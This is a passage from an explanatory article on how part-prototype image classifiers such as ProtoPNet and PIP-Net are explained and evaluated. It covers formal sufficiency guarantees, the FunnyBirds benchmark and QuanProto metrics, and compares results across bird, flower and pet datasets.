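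Knowing the patch's distances to two prototypes limits its position more tightly, because the patch must lie where two spheres intersect. If the prototypes are 5 apart and the patch is 3 from one and 4 from the other, the patch lies exactly 2.4 from a known point on the line between them. The algorithm encloses the intersection in a sphere of that radius and shrinks that sphere with each additional known distance.

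The program adds pairs until the class is certain, then tries removing each one and keeps only those needed for certainty. The result is subset-minimal: removing any pair would leave the class uncertain, although a different, smaller set might exist. The running time of this search grows with the square of the explanation's length, while exact methods that look for sufficient sets of pixels must solve an NP-hard problem.

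### Hundreds of prototypes for one bird

Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of several datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class. The table gives the average size of a sufficient explanation. The latent grid has only one cell for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Dataset | Prototypes, correct predictions | Prototypes, wrong predictions | Pairs, correct predictions | Pairs, wrong predictions |
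|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 37 | 62 | 7 | 19 |
| Stanford Cars | 12 | 141 | 992 | 31,634 |
| Oxford Pets | 68 | 123 | 749 | 18,130 |
| Oxford Flowers | 194 | 526 | 395 | 974 |
| CUB-200-2011 | 217 | 352 | 671 | 98,000 |

The pairs in the explanation come from the triangle inequality. Explaining a correct bird prediction takes 217 of the 2,000 prototypes on average, far more than anyone would read. Geometry helps greatly on CIFAR-10, but on larger grids the explanation has to constrain many cells separately. For wrong predictions on birds and pets, the explanation included every possible pair.

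Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's usual explanations for these models are misleading, but the averages don't quite establish this. For correctly classified cars the mean is 12 prototypes, so many individual photographs might need fewer than ten. The standard for "misleading" is also strict, since an explanation counts as misleading if some possible set of scores would fit it but give another class, even if no real photograph produces those scores.

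They suggest that the size of an explanation could indicate uncertainty, since wrong predictions need larger explanations. This is probably because wrong predictions often have only a small lead over the runner-up, so letting the hidden scores vary slightly is enough to reverse them. If so, the size of the lead would be a simpler indicator of uncertainty.

### Cosine similarity, PIP-Net and other designs

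The geometric method originally required Euclidean distance. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extends it to other networks. For cosine similarity, which doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the method uses the angle between two vectors, which does. If a latent patch has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to one prototype, and that prototype has a similarity of 0.2 to a second, the patch's similarity to the second lies between −0.25 and 0.61. For prototypes that are probability distributions with the same spread in every direction, the method converts each score back into a distance. ProtoPool subtracts the mean of the similarity map from its maximum, so the method finds the upper bound from the highest possible maximum and the lowest possible mean, and the lower bound from the lowest possible maximum and the highest possible mean.

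PIP-Net needs no geometry because a softmax makes the scores in each grid cell add up to 1. If one prototype scores 0.95 in a cell, the others share the remaining 0.05. Another method uses PIP-Net's sparse weights, starting with every prototype that has a non-zero weight for the predicted class, which determines that class's score exactly. It then assumes that every other prototype scores 1 and replaces these assumed scores with the actual ones until no other class can win.

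The table shows how many prototypes a sufficient explanation needed, with the standard deviation where available. The Gaussian network is a ProtoPNet whose prototypes are distributions.

| Network and method | CUB-200-2011 | Oxford Flowers | Oxford Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, top-k | 314 ± 218 | 199 ± 254 | 99 ± 72 |
| ProtoPool, top-k | 67 ± 44 | not trained | not trained |
| TesNet, top-k | 58 ± 156 | 295 ± 166 | about 16 |
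| Gaussian network, top-k | 95 ± 211 | 257 ± 237 | 63 ± 34 |
| PIP-Net, top-k | 18 ± 38 | 135 ± 29 | 131 ± 13 |
| PIP-Net, sparse weights | about 216 | 103 ± 55 | 30 ± 16 |

PIP-Net needed the fewest prototypes on birds and flowers, and TesNet needed the fewest on pets. PIP-Net's standard deviation on birds is twice its mean, so a few photographs with very long explanations must raise the average. Most bird photographs probably need fewer than 18.

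Soria and colleagues prefer to compare networks by relative size, which is an explanation's length divided by the greatest length possible for that method. By this measure, the softmax-based method is the best for PIP-Net on flowers, at 0.2% compared with 13.5% for sparse weights. But the softmax-based method lists 250 pairs, while the sparse-weight method lists 103 prototypes. Relative size can be small because a network has many cells and prototypes, even when the list is long to read.

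The geometric methods also scale poorly. On birds, they exceeded the time limit for TesNet and the Gaussian network. For ProtoPNet, the sphere method averaged 41 minutes per image, compared with one second for top-k.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers the step from latent scores to class. If another image produces scores that fit the explanation, the network must give it the same label. The guarantee does not explain how the backbone computes those scores. In the penguin example, the latent patch that scores 8 might depend on the beak, on the snow behind it or on traces of JPEG compression, and the explanation would be sufficient in each case.

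A sufficient explanation can also support a wrong prediction, as the figures for wrong predictions show. The guarantee relies on exact scores and weights, so a person who sees only the patches can't check it.

### Removing parts from artificial birds

Sufficiency is only one of the qualities that researchers look for. Many recent evaluations use Co-12, a list of twelve properties of good explanations from a 2023 review by Nauta and other researchers. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2024), in *ProtoS-ViT*, and *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* apply several of them to part-prototype networks:

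- correctness: whether the explanation reports what the model actually did
- completeness: how much of the model's behaviour it covers
- continuity: whether it stays the same after unimportant changes to the image
- contrastivity: whether it shows what distinguishes one class or prototype from another
- covariate complexity: whether its features make sense to a person
- compactness: how short it is

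It is hard to measure whether an explanation is correct on photographs, because nobody knows how important each part of a bird was to the model. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) therefore generated 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species for *FunnyBirds*. Each species has its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail, and a program can remove any of these parts. The training images also include birds with missing parts, each labelled with every species it could belong to, so the edited images are familiar to the model.

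An explanation assigns an importance to each part, for instance by adding up the values of a heat map over the beak. The correctness score compares the order of these importances with the order of the drops in the class score when the program removes each part. With $\rho_n$ as the rank correlation for image $n$, it is

$$\text{SD}=\frac12+\frac1{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n,$$

so a perfect order scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. Hesse and colleagues reported poor correctness for ProtoPNet, and its score was 0.24, worse than random. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, traced this to an error in the benchmark's code. They also replaced ProtoPNet's rectangles with its similarity maps, which are more precise.

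| What the metric checks | Rectangles, original code | Rectangles, corrected code | Similarity maps, corrected code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importances match the effects of removing parts (correctness) | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Explanations for two classes highlight each class's own parts (contrastivity) | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Highlighted parts are enough to identify the species | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
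| Keeping only the highlighted parts preserves the prediction | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Removing the highlighted parts changes the prediction | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Unimportant parts and objects are not highlighted | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

The corrected code alone raises ProtoPNet's overall FunnyBirds average from 0.48 to 0.69. Contrastivity stays close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The similarity maps score lower on three of the completeness tests because they highlight less. A rectangle that covers nearly the whole bird easily passes a test that keeps only the highlighted parts, because the test removes almost nothing.

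That test also measures a form of sufficiency. ProtoPNet passes it for 84% to 91% of the images, even though its formal explanations for real birds need hundreds of prototypes. The test removes the other parts to produce one alternative image, while the formal definition requires the decision to hold even for the worst possible hidden scores. The FunnyBirds explanation also combines all the predicted class's prototypes rather than the few that a person would see.

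The correctness score relies on each part contributing separately. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a species, removing only one changes little, so both appear unimportant. Turbé and colleagues found that their network, ProtoS-ViT, similarly compensates for a missing part by giving more weight to the others. The test for sets of parts that are enough to identify the species is based on the assumption that an accurate model must use one of these sets, so it leaves out images the model gets wrong.

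Hesse and colleagues also examined 1,000 patches that ProtoPNet had matched. Only 51% touched the same body part as the prototype's own patch, while 26.3% touched no part and 18.5% contained four or five. Some of these mismatches could come from badly placed crops, as they did for ProtoTree. The birds are also much simpler than real ones, so Hesse and colleagues recommend testing on natural photographs too. *ProtoQuant* (2026) still reports results on *FunnyBirds*, alongside purity and the test that alters pixels outside a crop.

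### Where the rankings disagree

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* compares ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net using QuanProto, a software library with 22 metrics, 13 of them new. All three models had a ResNet-50 backbone and a 7 by 7 grid. The researchers drew the matched regions with PRP and evaluated the five highest-scoring prototypes in each image. The table lists the main results, which are for CUB-200-2011 unless it names another dataset. NICO contains ten kinds of animal, and the researchers split it so that the test photographs had different backgrounds from the training photographs.

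| Metric | Best network | What the metric assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Local size: number of prototypes that score at least a tenth as high as the strongest (compactness) | PIP-Net on birds, ProtoPool on NICO | High-scoring prototypes matter whatever their weights |
| Distance between the cells where prototypes match (contrastivity) | PIP-Net | Prototypes that match different places show different things |
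| Change in matches after slight changes in colour, noise, blur and compression (continuity) | PIP-Net | These changes shouldn't matter to the model |
| Change in matches after random noise outside the highlighted box (completeness) | PIP-Net | The noise disturbs everything the match depended on |
| Share of the highlighted region that lies off the bird (covariate complexity) | ProtoPNet | The background is not a proper reason |
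| Agreement between a prototype's matches and one labelled body part (covariate complexity) | PIP-Net, slightly | A good prototype stands for one body part |

PIP-Net was also the most accurate, with 74.0% on birds compared with 70.2% for ProtoPNet and 67.3% for ProtoPool. These figures are well below those originally reported, partly because the researchers used the same coarse grid for every network. They compared the networks under common settings, which may not suit each design equally well.

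On birds, the average local size was 1,348 for ProtoPNet, 168 for ProtoPool and 68 for PIP-Net. On NICO, the averages were 16, 3 and 71, in the same order. PIP-Net's average stayed between 68 and 71 on all four datasets, so it may depend mainly on the grid, which has 49 cells that each tend to match one prototype. Local size does not take class weights into account, so it also counts prototypes that have no effect on the prediction.

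The results for contrastivity conflict even more. PIP-Net's prototypes were almost perfectly separated in QuanProto's test, but its contrastivity was zero when Turbé and colleagues tested it on FunnyBirds. QuanProto checks whether an image's prototypes match different places, while FunnyBirds checks whether explanations for different species highlight the parts that belong to each. A network can spread its matches over the whole bird and still fail to highlight the parts that distinguish the species.

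Turbé and colleagues attribute PIP-Net's score of zero to its latent patches, which hold information from elsewhere in the image. This may be only part of the cause, since misplaced explanations should still succeed about half the time by chance. FunnyBirds' formula counts ties as failures, so PIP-Net would also score zero if its explanations for the two species gave no importance to any of the relevant parts.

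Evidence that prototypes correspond to body parts is also mixed. QuanProto found low agreement with labelled parts for all three networks, although the original PIP-Net study had reported a purity of 0.63 with the same type of backbone. Purity covers only a prototype's ten strongest matches, while QuanProto's metric covers the whole test set, so a prototype that matches one body part in its best examples and several others in weaker ones can score high on purity and low on QuanProto's metric.

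Pruning deleted about 108 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 bird prototypes and lowered accuracy by 1 percentage point, but it hardly changed how much the prototypes overlapped with the background. Turbé and colleagues object to using this overlap to measure explanation quality. If a model recognises a seabird partly by the water, an explanation that highlights the water is correct, yet the metric penalises it.

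### Short explanations and sufficient ones

An explanation with few prototypes is more compact, but it may need hundreds to be sufficient. One compromise is to show a few and state how much they leave out. ProtoS-ViT displays its most important prototypes and the share of the class score they supply. It uses about six prototypes per bird photograph, chosen from 39 in total, and is 85.2% accurate. Turbé and colleagues criticise another network for using up to 40 prototypes per image but showing only a few.

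An explanation can account for a large share of a class's score and still be insufficient, because that share doesn't reflect the other classes' scores. In the penguin example, the royal beak supplies 80 of the royal penguin's 115 points, or 70%, but the emperor penguin could still score higher.

An explanation can be shorter if it only has to distinguish the predicted class from one other. A sufficient explanation for a bird must exclude all 199 other species, but a birdwatcher may only want to know why the photograph shows a clay-coloured sparrow rather than a Brewer's sparrow. With the top-k method, excluding one rival never takes more prototypes than excluding all of them. Soria and colleagues describe such contrastive explanations as a direct extension of their work. Merging or pruning prototypes would also shorten the lists, but the networks in their 2026 experiments used neither technique.

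Networks such as PIP-Net, which has sparse weights, can also be designed to need few prototypes, but this can make the patches less informative. On FunnyBirds, PIP-Net used about one prototype per image. If one latent patch collects evidence from the whole bird, its score may be enough to determine the species, even though the crop shown to a person contains only a small part of that evidence.
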